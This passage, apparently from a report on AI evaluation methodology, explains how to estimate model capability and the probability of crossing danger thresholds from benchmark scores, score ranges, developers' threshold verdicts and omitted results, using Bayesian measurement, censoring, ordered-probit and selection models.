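| Four-option questions | −0.03 | 0.37 | under 1% |
| Five questions that nobody can get right | 0.80 | 0.32 | 19% |
| Best of five independent attempts | −1.54 | 0.21 | under 1% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If a model always repeated its first result, the extra attempts would add nothing and the estimate would stay at 0.49. The correct estimate for a best-of-five score lies between 0.49 and −1.54, a range about seven times as wide as the standard error in the first row. An analyst who doesn't know the number of attempts should include that uncertainty in the measurement model rather than assume the convenient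 case.

Averaging over repeated runs is safer, but it reduces the standard error less than the same number of independent answers would. Suppose lab A ran all 50 questions four times. If the 200 answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.15. If two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers carry as much information as 80 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.23. Even unlimited repetition would only reduce it to 0.21, because the lab would still have tested the model on just 50 questions.

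### How Epoch AI put 38 benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI published the first version of its index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in 2025. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors worked there. The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excludes any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. It applies the logistic curve to whole benchmarks and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

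Scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. The model fixes the scale by assigning one benchmark, a commonsense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. Epoch later relabeled the scale for the public index.

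The curve described the data fairly well. Predicted scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures come from the same scores used to fit the curve, so they are weaker evidence of how well it would predict a new result. According to the paper, the fit also probably exaggerated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Almost every model did badly on them, and near the bottom of the curve a hard test and an extremely hard one produce similar scores. Models often score this low on dangerous-capability tests when a developer first introduces them.

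Least squares gives a prediction error of 5 percentage points the same weight on a noisy benchmark as on a precise one, and the same weight at a score of 97% as at 50%. The error bars also couldn't be read directly as probabilities. They showed how far one model's capability could move from its best value before the total error grew by 5%.

### The Bayesian version

The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It keeps the logistic curve and replaces least squares with a measurement model for scores. If a model's expected score on a benchmark is μ, its actual score follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with

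mean = μ

standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b, the benchmark's own noise level, is the standard deviation of the score when the expected score is 50%. The standard deviation shrinks as the expected score nears 0% or 100%, much as it does when the only noise is luck on individual questions.

The prior for a typical benchmark's σ_b centers on 0.1. Luck alone would scatter scores by that amount on a test with 25 questions, but many benchmarks have hundreds. The noise term therefore has to cover more than luck, including differences in how people ran the test and the particular strengths of each model. This correction is also important for developers' reports. If lab A's score has this extra noise on top of the luck from its 50 questions, the standard error rises from 0.29 to 0.50, and the chance of being above the threshold rises from 3% to about 9%. A simple binomial calculation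 includes only the luck, so it would badly underestimate the chance of being above the threshold, which is the possibility that matters most.

Epoch AI gives the slopes and noise levels hierarchical priors, which partially pool them across benchmarks. Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors from −50 to 50. Epoch AI fixes the scale by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to multiply to one, so it no longer depends on WinoGrande.

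Epoch then stretches and shifts each posterior draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 keep their fixed scores. These two anchor models therefore have no uncertainty on the public index, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An analyst who wanted to place a danger threshold on the index would have to use the unscaled draws, because GPT-5's true distance from that threshold is no better known than any other model's.

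Bogaart and colleagues report that switching the ECI to a Bayesian model moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The main gain is in comparing models. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of posterior draws in which it scores higher. For GPT-6 Astra, that probability is 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Claude Fable 5.1. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives these direct comparisons and better-justified uncertainty as reasons for the change.

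### Perfect scores

The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch clips these scores before fitting, changing 0% to 0.1% and 100% to 99.9%. A model needs four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, but it keeps all its other scores, including perfect ones, so some scores still have to be clipped. Six days after Epoch announced the new version, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on the clipping values chosen.

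Suppose a model gets everything right on a test with difficulty 0, slope 1 and a noise level of 0.1, and the analyst wants to know whether its expected score is 98% or 90%. Under the formula, clipping the score at 99.9% instead of 99% multiplies the odds in favor of 98% by about 85, although the model's answers are the same. This happens because the beta curve for an expected score of 98% rises steeply as the score approaches 100%, while the curve for 90% falls to zero, so a small change in the clipped score greatly changes their ratio.

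Liao and colleagues use a different measurement model for continuous scores, a normal distribution for the logit of the score. It can't handle a score of exactly 100% either, and clipping affects it even more. These are the capabilities that best fit a perfect score on the same test:

| Perfect score replaced by | Beta distribution | Normal distribution on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
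| 99.9% | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 4.9 | 9.2 |

If the perfect score were the only evidence, the difference between the first two rows of the beta column would change a model's estimate by about 4 index points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 10 on one with WeirdML's. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 led Astra by 5 points in November 2026. The shift should usually be much smaller, because models on the index have several other scores that dilute the effect. A dangerous-capability domain may have only two or three tests, which leaves less to dilute the effect.

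Clipping can also turn a perfect score into evidence against very high capability. In the beta model with scores clipped at 99.9%, a perfect result on this test is about 14 times less likely at a capability of 8 than at 4.4. At 8, the distribution is concentrated even closer to 1 than 99.9%, so the clipped score is too low to fit it well. This inference is clearly wrong, because the AI model could not have scored higher.

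Treating a perfect score as a lower bound, a form of interval censoring, would fix this. The measurement term would then be the probability of scoring at or above some high value. That probability rises with capability and levels off near one, so a perfect score would make low capability values unlikely without distinguishing between high ones. The upper end of the estimate would come from harder tests or from the prior, and the published intervals for models with many perfect scores would probably widen at the top. Estimates of benchmark slopes and noise levels would also change, because they would no longer be fitted to an invented 99.9%.

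When the analyst knows the number of questions, the binomial model already behaves this way. The probability of 50 correct answers out of 50 is 40% at a capability of 4, 88% at 6 and 98% at 8. But the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After a perfect score, the most probable capability is 2.8 with a prior standard deviation of 1, and 3.9 with a standard deviation of 2. Both are well above the danger threshold, so the choice of prior would matter little for a verdict on this lab, but it would matter for a forecast of the lab's capability next year.

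### Very small tests

Tests in which a model works through long tasks with software tools are expensive, and a developer may run only a dozen. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases. The framework models the number of correct answers with a binomial distribution, and the logit of the success rate as a sum of terms for the AI model, the domain, the individual question and the testing conditions. It partially pools terms of the same kind, such as those for related subdomains. Because it uses the raw answers, it can distinguish repeated runs of the same question from new questions and does not need to clip any values.

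Luettgau and colleagues argue that capability thresholds need a probabilistic treatment. If a company sets a threshold of 25% on some test, a rule based only on the score has to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous, though few people would. The probability that the model's true success rate exceeds the threshold changes more gradually. Suppose a lab tests its model on 12 tasks and every success rate is equally plausible beforehand. The chance that the true rate exceeds 25% is 33% if the model solves two tasks, 58% if it solves three, and 79% if it solves four.

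HiBayES reports that its method gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points. That stability comes from partial pooling, which is reliable only to the extent that the tests are similar. Suppose the model that solved three of 12 tasks averages 50% on related tests, and that capability on such tests typically differs from the average by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Pooling raises its estimated success rate from 25% to 40%, and the chance that it is above the threshold from 58% to 96%. This is right if the 12 tasks measure much the same skill as the other tests. If they measure the one step that the model can't do, such as the hands-on part of a laboratory protocol, pooling produces a false alarm. The method also needs answers to individual questions, so a developer or government institute with access to them can use it fully, while an outside analyst with only the totals can use its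 structure but little of its detail.

### Does the curve invent the units?

All these methods convert scores to capability with an S-shaped curve that their designers chose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that the units of capability come from this choice. On the logistic curve, improving from 27% to 50% and from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability, but nothing in the scores shows that the two improvements are equally large. The essay compares this with IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 115 and 130 because test designers fit the results to a bell curve.

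An analyst can test how much the choice of curve matters by refitting the model with other curves. The table shows scores on lab A's test converted to capability using the logistic curve, a curve based on the normal distribution, and a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. All three are equally steep at the midpoint.

| Score | Logistic | Normal | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
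| 73% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 1.88 | 1.52 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.62 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.71 | 1.96 |

Lab A's estimate barely changes, but the curve matters a great deal for a lab near the ceiling. An improvement from 95% to 99% is worth 1.65 units on the logistic curve and 0.16 on the straight line. The essay acknowledges that using one common curve is a fairly minor issue for the Epoch index. Index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so most reasonable curves would produce similar results. Models on the index also have scores on many benchmarks of different difficulty, and usually some are in the middle range, where the curves agree.

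Refitting with one alternative curve at a time does not answer the deeper objection that the index assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark, apart from position and steepness. According to the essay, designers build new benchmarks to separate the current best models. Suppose real progress slowed while new benchmarks covered increasingly narrow ranges of ability. Scores could keep climbing at the old rate, and only the assumption of a shared shape allows the fit to distinguish this from steady progress. If each benchmark may have its own shape, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

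This objection seems correct, and guessing floors alone show that benchmarks differ in shape. An analyst can reduce the problem by giving each test its own floor and ceiling where the format is known, and by checking whether the results hold when each AI model is scored only on benchmarks older than it. Neither step proves that a unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

How much the choice of scale matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. Whether lab A is above the danger threshold is a question of order, and stretching the scale moves the lab and the threshold together. The answer changes only to the extent that a normal prior on the new scale is a different assumption from a normal prior on the old one. Estimated rates of progress depend much more on the scale. In the 2025 paper, Epoch AI found that the logarithm of the length of tasks a model can complete rises roughly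 in a straight line with its capability. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year therefore means that task length grows exponentially, becoming 7.6 times longer each year. According to the essay, if task length were the true measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5.

The drift term in a pooled model needs a scale on which progress is roughly steady, and the logistic scale has been a convenient one so far. This supports using it for short forecasts, but gives much less support to claims that AI capability itself is accelerating or slowing down.

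## Ranges, bounds and threshold verdicts

Lab B reported only that its score was between 50% and 70%, and lab C reported only a verdict. Each form of report needs its own measurement term.

### The probability of landing inside a range

Lab B took the same 50-question test as lab A, so luck affected its score in the same way. On the logit scale its score is its true capability plus an error of about 0.29, and the limits of 50% and 70% become 0 and 0.85. Statisticians call this interval censoring: the analyst knows that the score lies between two limits, but not where. The measurement term is the total probability of all the scores inside the interval:

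P(range | θ) = Φ((0.85 − θ)/0.29) − Φ((0 − θ)/0.29)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The term equals about 86% in the middle of the band, 50% at a capability of 0, 30% at 1, and almost 0% at −1.

Multiplying by the prior gives lab B a posterior mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.36. Counting the possible results exactly, from 25 to 35 correct answers, gives the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.37. Lab A's exact score gave a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so publishing a range instead of a score loses little information here. The range is about as informative as an exact score on a 29-question test. The chance that lab B is above the danger threshold falls from 16% to about 4%.

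Reporting a range instead of an exact score loses more information when the test has more questions. With 500 questions, an exact score would reduce the standard deviation to 0.09, while the same range would leave it at 0.26. Most of the remaining uncertainty would then come from the lab's wording.

This assumes that lab B would have published the same limits for any score between them, as it would if it used fixed bands. If it instead published its score plus or minus 10 points, it in effect published a score of 60%. The posterior mean would still be 0.37, but the standard deviation would be 0.28. A range can also be a margin of error, but lab B's is too narrow for that, since a 95% margin around 60% on 50 questions runs from about 46% to 74%. When a developer doesn't explain its ranges, it is safer to assume fixed bands because they leave more uncertainty, but that assumption isn't safe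 if the developer chose the upper limit to avoid an alarming number.

### One-sided statements and charts

If lab B had written only "above 50%", the measurement term would be

P(above 50% | θ) = Φ(θ/0.29)

Without the upper limit, the posterior mean would be 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.64, and the chance of being above the danger threshold would be 32% instead of 4%, so nearly all the reassurance in lab B's report comes from that limit. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th-percentile human on an RNA task also gives only a lower limit, and that limit is uncertain because it depends on how capable the 57 people in the comparison were. A perfect score also shows only that capability is above some level, so a lower bound suits it better than clipping.

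Sometimes the limit is another AI model. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If both models take a test like lab A's, the chance that Sonnet 5 scores lower is

P(Sonnet lower | θ) = Φ((θ_Mythos − θ_Sonnet)/0.41)

where 0.41 is the combined error of the two scores. Suppose there were five such tests with independent errors. Equally capable models would produce five Sonnet losses only 3% of the time, but if Mythos 5 were ahead by 0.41, the chance would be 42%. The statement is thus decent evidence about the order of the two models. It says little about Sonnet 5's absolute level unless the analyst knows Mythos 5's.

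A value an analyst reads off a chart is a narrow range. If a bar seems to stand at 62%, give or take 2 points, lab A's model got 30, 31 or 32 questions right out of 50, and the standard error of its estimated capability rises only from 0.29 to 0.30. The same reading error matters much more near the top of the scale. A bar at about 98% could mean 48, 49 or 50 correct answers, for which the best-fitting capabilities are 3.2, 3.9 and infinity.

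### Verdicts and cutpoints

A verdict is also a range, but the analyst doesn't see its limits. Suppose lab C forms a private estimate m of its model's capability from everything it knows, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. It announces "below the threshold" if m is less than its verdict cutpoint c, the capability at which it switches from one verdict to the other. Since m = θ + error, the lab says "below" whenever the error is less than c − θ, so

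P("below" | θ) = Φ((c − θ)/σ)

With more than two levels, each verdict has a cutpoint on either side. For a middle level between c₁ and c₂, the probability is

P("middle" | θ) = Φ((c₂ − θ)/σ) − Φ((c₁ − θ)/σ)

This is the ordered probit model. It has the same form as lab B's range, with cutpoints in place of published limits and errors of judgment in place of luck on the questions.

If lab C's cutpoint is 1, the danger threshold itself, and its judgment noise σ is 0.5, the probability that it reports "below" is 98% at a capability of 0, 50% at 1 and 2% at 2. After a "below" report, the posterior has a mean of −0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 0 and 1 before. The chance that lab C is above the threshold falls from 16% to 4%, the same as for lab B, although the analyst knows far less about lab C's capability than about lab B's. The verdict makes high capabilities unlikely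 but can't distinguish a mediocre model from a very weak one, since both would almost certainly be judged "below".

An "above" verdict would have moved the estimate much further, because the analyst already expected "below" with a probability of 81%. It would have raised the mean to 1.29 and the probability that the model is above the threshold to 67%. That probability would not have reached 100%, because the lab's judgment is imperfect and a model just below the threshold is much more common under this prior than one far above it.

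Another developer might use a different cutpoint. The table varies only the cutpoint, with the danger threshold fixed at 1 and the noise at 0.5.

| Cutpoint | Mean after "below" | Chance above threshold after "below" | Chance above threshold after "above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.48 | 1% | 46% |
| 1.0 | −0.29 | 4% | 67% |
| 1.5 | −0.16 | 9% | 86% |

A "below" verdict is therefore more reassuring from a cautious lab than from a bold one, and an "above" verdict is less alarming. The analyst can give each developer its own cutpoint and draw the cutpoints from a common distribution, much as survey statisticians do for expert coders with different standards.

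Uncertainty about a cutpoint has little effect on a single estimate. If lab C's cutpoint could be off by 0.5 in either direction, the total noise becomes √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. The posterior mean stays at −0.29 and the chance of being above the threshold rises to 5%. But the same error affects every verdict lab C issues, so averaging ten of them won't remove it. If lab C publishes only verdicts, they depend only on the gap between its model's capability and its cutpoint, so readers can't tell whether the model is weak or the cutpoint is high.

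### How the frameworks word their levels

Developers' safety frameworks don't supply cutpoints for the scores because they define their levels by possible harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework gives no details of the evaluations behind these levels. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but in November it was still assessing models against High and Critical.

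The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It meets the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in any detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

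Developers also change their threshold definitions. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the changes of May 2026. A model that Anthropic judged below CB-2 in April might have received a different verdict in June. The analyst should let a developer's cutpoint shift when its framework changes, because otherwise a change in definition will appear as a change in estimated capability.

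The judgment noise can change too. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, it acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A statistical model with constant noise would give too much weight to such verdicts just as they become most important.

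### Why a verdict is a decision

A developer issues a verdict partly to determine what it will do next, so the cutpoint depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the lab's own probability that its model is above a danger threshold T. If it takes precautions, it risks imposing a needless cost F, with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, it risks a missed danger that costs M, with probability p. Precautions are worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

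p > F/(F + M)

Suppose the lab considers a missed danger nine times as costly as a false alarm. It then takes precautions whenever p exceeds 10%. If its private estimate has a standard error s, and it relies on that estimate alone, the cutpoint is

c = T − 1.28s

because a normal variable has a 10% chance of exceeding its mean by more than 1.28 standard deviations. With T at 1 and s at 0.5, the cutpoint is 0.36.

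The verdict therefore depends on three things besides capability: the quality of the evidence, the lab's safety margin and the state of its safeguards. If the lab improves its tests and halves s, the cutpoint rises from 0.36 to 0.68, and the chance that a model with a capability of 0.5 triggers precautions falls from 61% to 24%. The safety margin is larger the more the lab fears missing a danger. If the lab has already built its safeguards, switching them on is less of a burden. Halving F lowers the cutpoint from 0.36 to about 0.19.

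The launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows all three. Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which adds protections against theft of the model's files and against its misuse for weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic had also been preparing the safeguards since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and could remove them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

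OpenAI did something similar two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT agent system card* treats the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that the classification meant the model could give such help. An analyst who codes the rating simply as "above the threshold" makes the same mistake.

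The scores suggest that the change in classification came at least partly from OpenAI's decision. According to *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, the system performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, yet OpenAI had put o3 below High in biology. A statistical model with a fixed cutpoint would infer that capability jumped between the two. But the cutpoint may have moved, or both systems may have been close to it. If two equally capable models sat exactly on a cutpoint, errors of judgment alone would put the first below it and the second above it a quarter of the time.

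Once a developer adopts a precaution for one model, it can give later models the same rating almost automatically. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating as ChatGPT Agent in nearly the same words, citing its treatment of the earlier model. The second rating is weak evidence that capability rose further, because OpenAI would have had to explain its decision only if it had dropped the rating.

An analyst also cannot infer a verdict from the safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both weapons thresholds with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it judged that the model met only the lower one. The essay proposes warning levels between the thresholds, which would also help with estimation by narrowing the intervals.

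### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then unreleased. On August 18 it wrote that Astra "may" meet the threshold, and by early September it had concluded that Astra did. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits for them.

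The two phrases need separate cutpoints. Suppose a lab with judgment noise of 0.5 rules out the danger level only when it is at least 90% sure, so when its private estimate is below 0.36. It announces that a model has reached the level when that is more likely than not, so when the estimate is above 1. "Cannot rule out" covers the estimates in between:

P("cannot rule out" | θ) = Φ((1 − θ)/0.5) − Φ((0.36 − θ)/0.5)

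P("has reached" | θ) = 1 − Φ((1 − θ)/0.5)

As capability increases, the probability that a lab reports "has reached" keeps rising towards one. The probability that it reports "cannot rule out" rises, peaks at a capability of 0.68 and then falls, because a lab with a much stronger model would report "has reached" instead.

| What the lab publishes | Its private estimate | Posterior mean | Chance above threshold |
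|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruled out" | below 0.36 | −0.54 | under 1% |
| "Cannot rule out" | 0.36 to 1 | 0.53 | 16% |
| "Has reached" | above 1 | 1.29 | 67% |
| Only that precautions are in force | above 0.36 | 0.91 | 41% |

A verdict of "cannot rule out" leaves the probability that an AI model is above the threshold at 16%, the same as in the prior. But it raises the mean capability estimate by half a unit and makes very weak and very strong models both less likely. Coding the verdict as "has reached" would overstate the probability of being above the threshold about fourfold.

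The last row applies when a developer uses one label for every model it has not cleared. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, for example, the same protections covered models over the threshold and models not clearly under it. For Opus 4, however, Anthropic added that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, which points to the middle category. It also ruled out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3, which gives the analyst an upper limit.

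Small differences in wording are worth recording for the same reason. Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have them, which reads more like a finding than a precaution. On CB-2, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short but called this a much less clear judgment than for previous models. If lab C had hedged in this way, and the hedge meant that its private estimate lay between 0.5 and 1, the chance that it was above the threshold would be 19% instead of 4%. A hedged "below" can therefore be slightly more worrying than no report.

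The numbers depend on cutpoints that no developer publishes, and companies don't always choose their words as carefully as this approach assumes. Lawyers and press officers may also influence the wording. It seems reasonable to give "cannot rule out" its own category but estimate its distance from "has reached" using the data and a broad prior.

### A threshold on the rate of progress

Some verdicts concern the rate of AI progress rather than the level of one model's capability. There are two ways to meet Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research. A company's models meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automated research. In the pooled model, a verdict on this second route is evidence about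 a slope, so its measurement term should compare the drift b with twice the baseline rate.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares two Anthropic documents whose verdicts on a threshold differ but can both be true. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model does not meet the threshold. In a securities filing a day later, Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The first verdict applies to Mythos 5.2 on its release date, and the second to a later stage of Anthropic's progress. An analyst who applied both to Mythos 5.2 would find a contradiction, and a compromise between them would accurately describe neither the model nor the later stage.

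The same case shows that a verdict can leave out how close an estimate is to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, but "less than 2" would also have been true of 1.1. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view.

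### Scores and the verdicts based on them

Many system cards contain both test scores and a verdict, and the verdict usually rests partly on those scores. The correct joint term is

P(score, verdict | θ) = P(score | θ) × P(verdict | score, θ)

When lab A's verdict rests only on its published score, the last factor is the same at every level of capability and drops out. Using lab C's verdict term instead would lower lab A's mean from 0.45 to 0.41 and roughly halve its chance of being above the threshold, which starts at about 3%. This error always makes the analyst too confident, and it grows with each additional verdict based on the same answers.

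A developer usually also has evidence that it doesn't publish. Suppose lab A's experts examine the model and form an impression with an error of 0.5. The lab averages that impression with the 0.49 implied by the score, and compares the average with a cutpoint of 1. If the verdict is "below", the analyst learns only that the experts' impression was less than 1.51, which the analyst would have expected from the score, so the mean moves only from 0.45 to 0.44. A verdict of "above" would mean that the experts were far more impressed than the score suggested, and would raise the mean to 0.76 and the chance that the model is above the threshold to 16%.

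A verdict adds the most information when it disagrees with the published scores, as Anthropic's did for Mythos 5.1 in biology, where the automated results were strong but the experts were unimpressed. If the scores already predict the verdict, leaving it out loses almost no information, and is the sensible default when the analyst can't tell how much unpublished evidence the developer had. The verdict on Sonnet 5 in AI research is easy to leave out because Anthropic explicitly based it on the comparison with Mythos 5. The three statements about Astra also overlap. The last mostly replaces the earlier two, although OpenAI was still developing the model in August, so its capability may have changed.

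Some cards make the overlap easier to see. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess High or Critical capability separately from "additional informational assessments". An analyst can combine the verdict with the additional results more safely than with the results used to assess capability, though OpenAI's staff presumably saw the additional results too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol got the same ratings in cybersecurity and biology, but that only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI issued both models' ratings on the same day, presumably with the same cutpoint, so the difference is fairly good evidence that Astra is stronger in that domain, even if nobody outside OpenAI knows the cutpoint.

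Reports that followed the STREAM standard would supply some of the missing information. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose which results would change their conclusion and whether they set those conditions in advance. They also ask for any notable disagreements over how to interpret the results, which would be rare direct evidence of the size of the judgment noise.

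## Missing evaluations and unpublished results

Lab D published nothing, so there is no number or wording to interpret. The omission's implications for the lab's capability depend on why the result is absent.

### Why a result is absent

Sometimes the developer never ran the test, perhaps because it lacked time or money or expected an unremarkable result. OpenAI told TechCrunch in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 would get no system card because it was not a frontier model, which suggests that the missing results would not have been alarming. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows companies to use methods below the state of the art only if those methods can conclusively rule out the risk. An advanced test may therefore be missing because a simpler one had already ruled out the risk.

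In other cases the developer ran the test and withheld the result. Outsiders can rarely confirm this, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. The study graded 186 developers' release reports on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, and included ten interviews with people from organizations that build models. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown they could do it. One interviewee's explanation was that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Other gaps, such as those on privacy, came partly from a lack of reliable methods. The study didn't cover dangerous capabilities, where it is less obvious which results look bad, since a high score in hacking may both alarm regulators and impress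 customers.

A developer may also have retired a test because strong models all score near the top, as Anthropic did with its older tests of AI research ability. It may have withheld details it judged too hazardous to publish, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for some biology results. Or the result may concern a model the developer hasn't released.

Some results that appear to be missing are only late. Google published its verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro after launching the model, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but published its model card about six weeks later. An analyst coding the data between release and publication would have recorded both as omissions.

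Even when a missing result is well documented, the reason for it is often unclear. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that commits it to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that the omission broke California law, while OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies.

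Some of the four missing tiers matter more to a pooled model than others. OpenAI had already judged Astra Critical in cybersecurity under its older Preparedness Framework, so a cyber tier would have added little. According to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so that category has no published verdict. OpenAI may never have assessed it, or may have kept the assessment private.

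### Three classes of missing data

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin divided missing data into three classes, according to what determines whether a value is missing. Let y be a test result, let x be everything else the analyst can see (such as release dates and other scores), and let R equal 1 if the developer publishes y and 0 otherwise.

- Missing completely at random: P(R | y, x) = P(R). Publication depends on nothing relevant.
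- Missing at random: P(R | y, x) = P(R | x). Publication depends only on things the analyst can see.
- Missing not at random: P(R | y, x) still depends on y after the analyst has accounted for x.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because data can be missing at random even when a strict rule determines every gap. For example, if a lab runs a test only on models released after June, the release date explains each missing result.

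In the first two classes, the probability of an omission is the same at every level of capability once x is known. The term drops out, and the analyst can ignore the gap as long as x is in the model. The third class is what this approach calls informative omission, and it needs a term of its own. The reason for an absence doesn't always settle its class:

| Why the result is absent | At random if | Not at random if |
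|---|---|---|
| The lab never ran the test | it ran out of time or money | it expected a particular result |
| The lab withheld the result | it withholds that test for every model | it withholds only certain results |
| The lab retired the test | earlier models' published scores led to the decision | unpublished scores led to it |
| Publication would be hazardous | the subject alone makes it so | it is hazardous because the model succeeded |
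| The model is unreleased | it is waiting for a fixed launch date | its capability is delaying the launch |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, lists four common patterns of missing results. Older models have been tested on fewer questions, expensive models have been tested on fewer benchmarks, closed models can't be given tests that must run on the tester's own machines, and some models are never given tests on which they would probably do badly. The chapter treats all four as violations of the missing-at-random assumption, which seems too strong for at least the first. Its example of that pattern is LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose table of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8% full because older models were tested on only 713 or 880 of the problems. Newer models tend to be more capable, so the gaps are related to capability, but a statistical model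 that includes release dates accounts for much of that relationship. The last pattern is harder to handle because the data available to the analyst don't fully explain it.

### A selection model for lab D

A selection model gives omission its own probability, which can depend on capability:

P(omitted | θ) = Φ(−0.5 + γθ)

γ measures how strongly the decision to report depends on a model's capability. If γ is positive, stronger models are more likely to go unreported, and if it is negative, weaker ones are. A model with a capability of 0 goes unreported 31% of the time whatever γ is.

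Multiplying this by the standard normal prior gives a posterior with

mean = (γ/s) × φ(0.5/s) / Φ(−0.5/s), where s = √(1 + γ²)

and φ is the height of the normal curve. With γ at 0.5, the mean is 0.447 × 1.103, or 0.49.

| γ | Chance of omission at −1, 0 and 1 | Posterior mean | Chance above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
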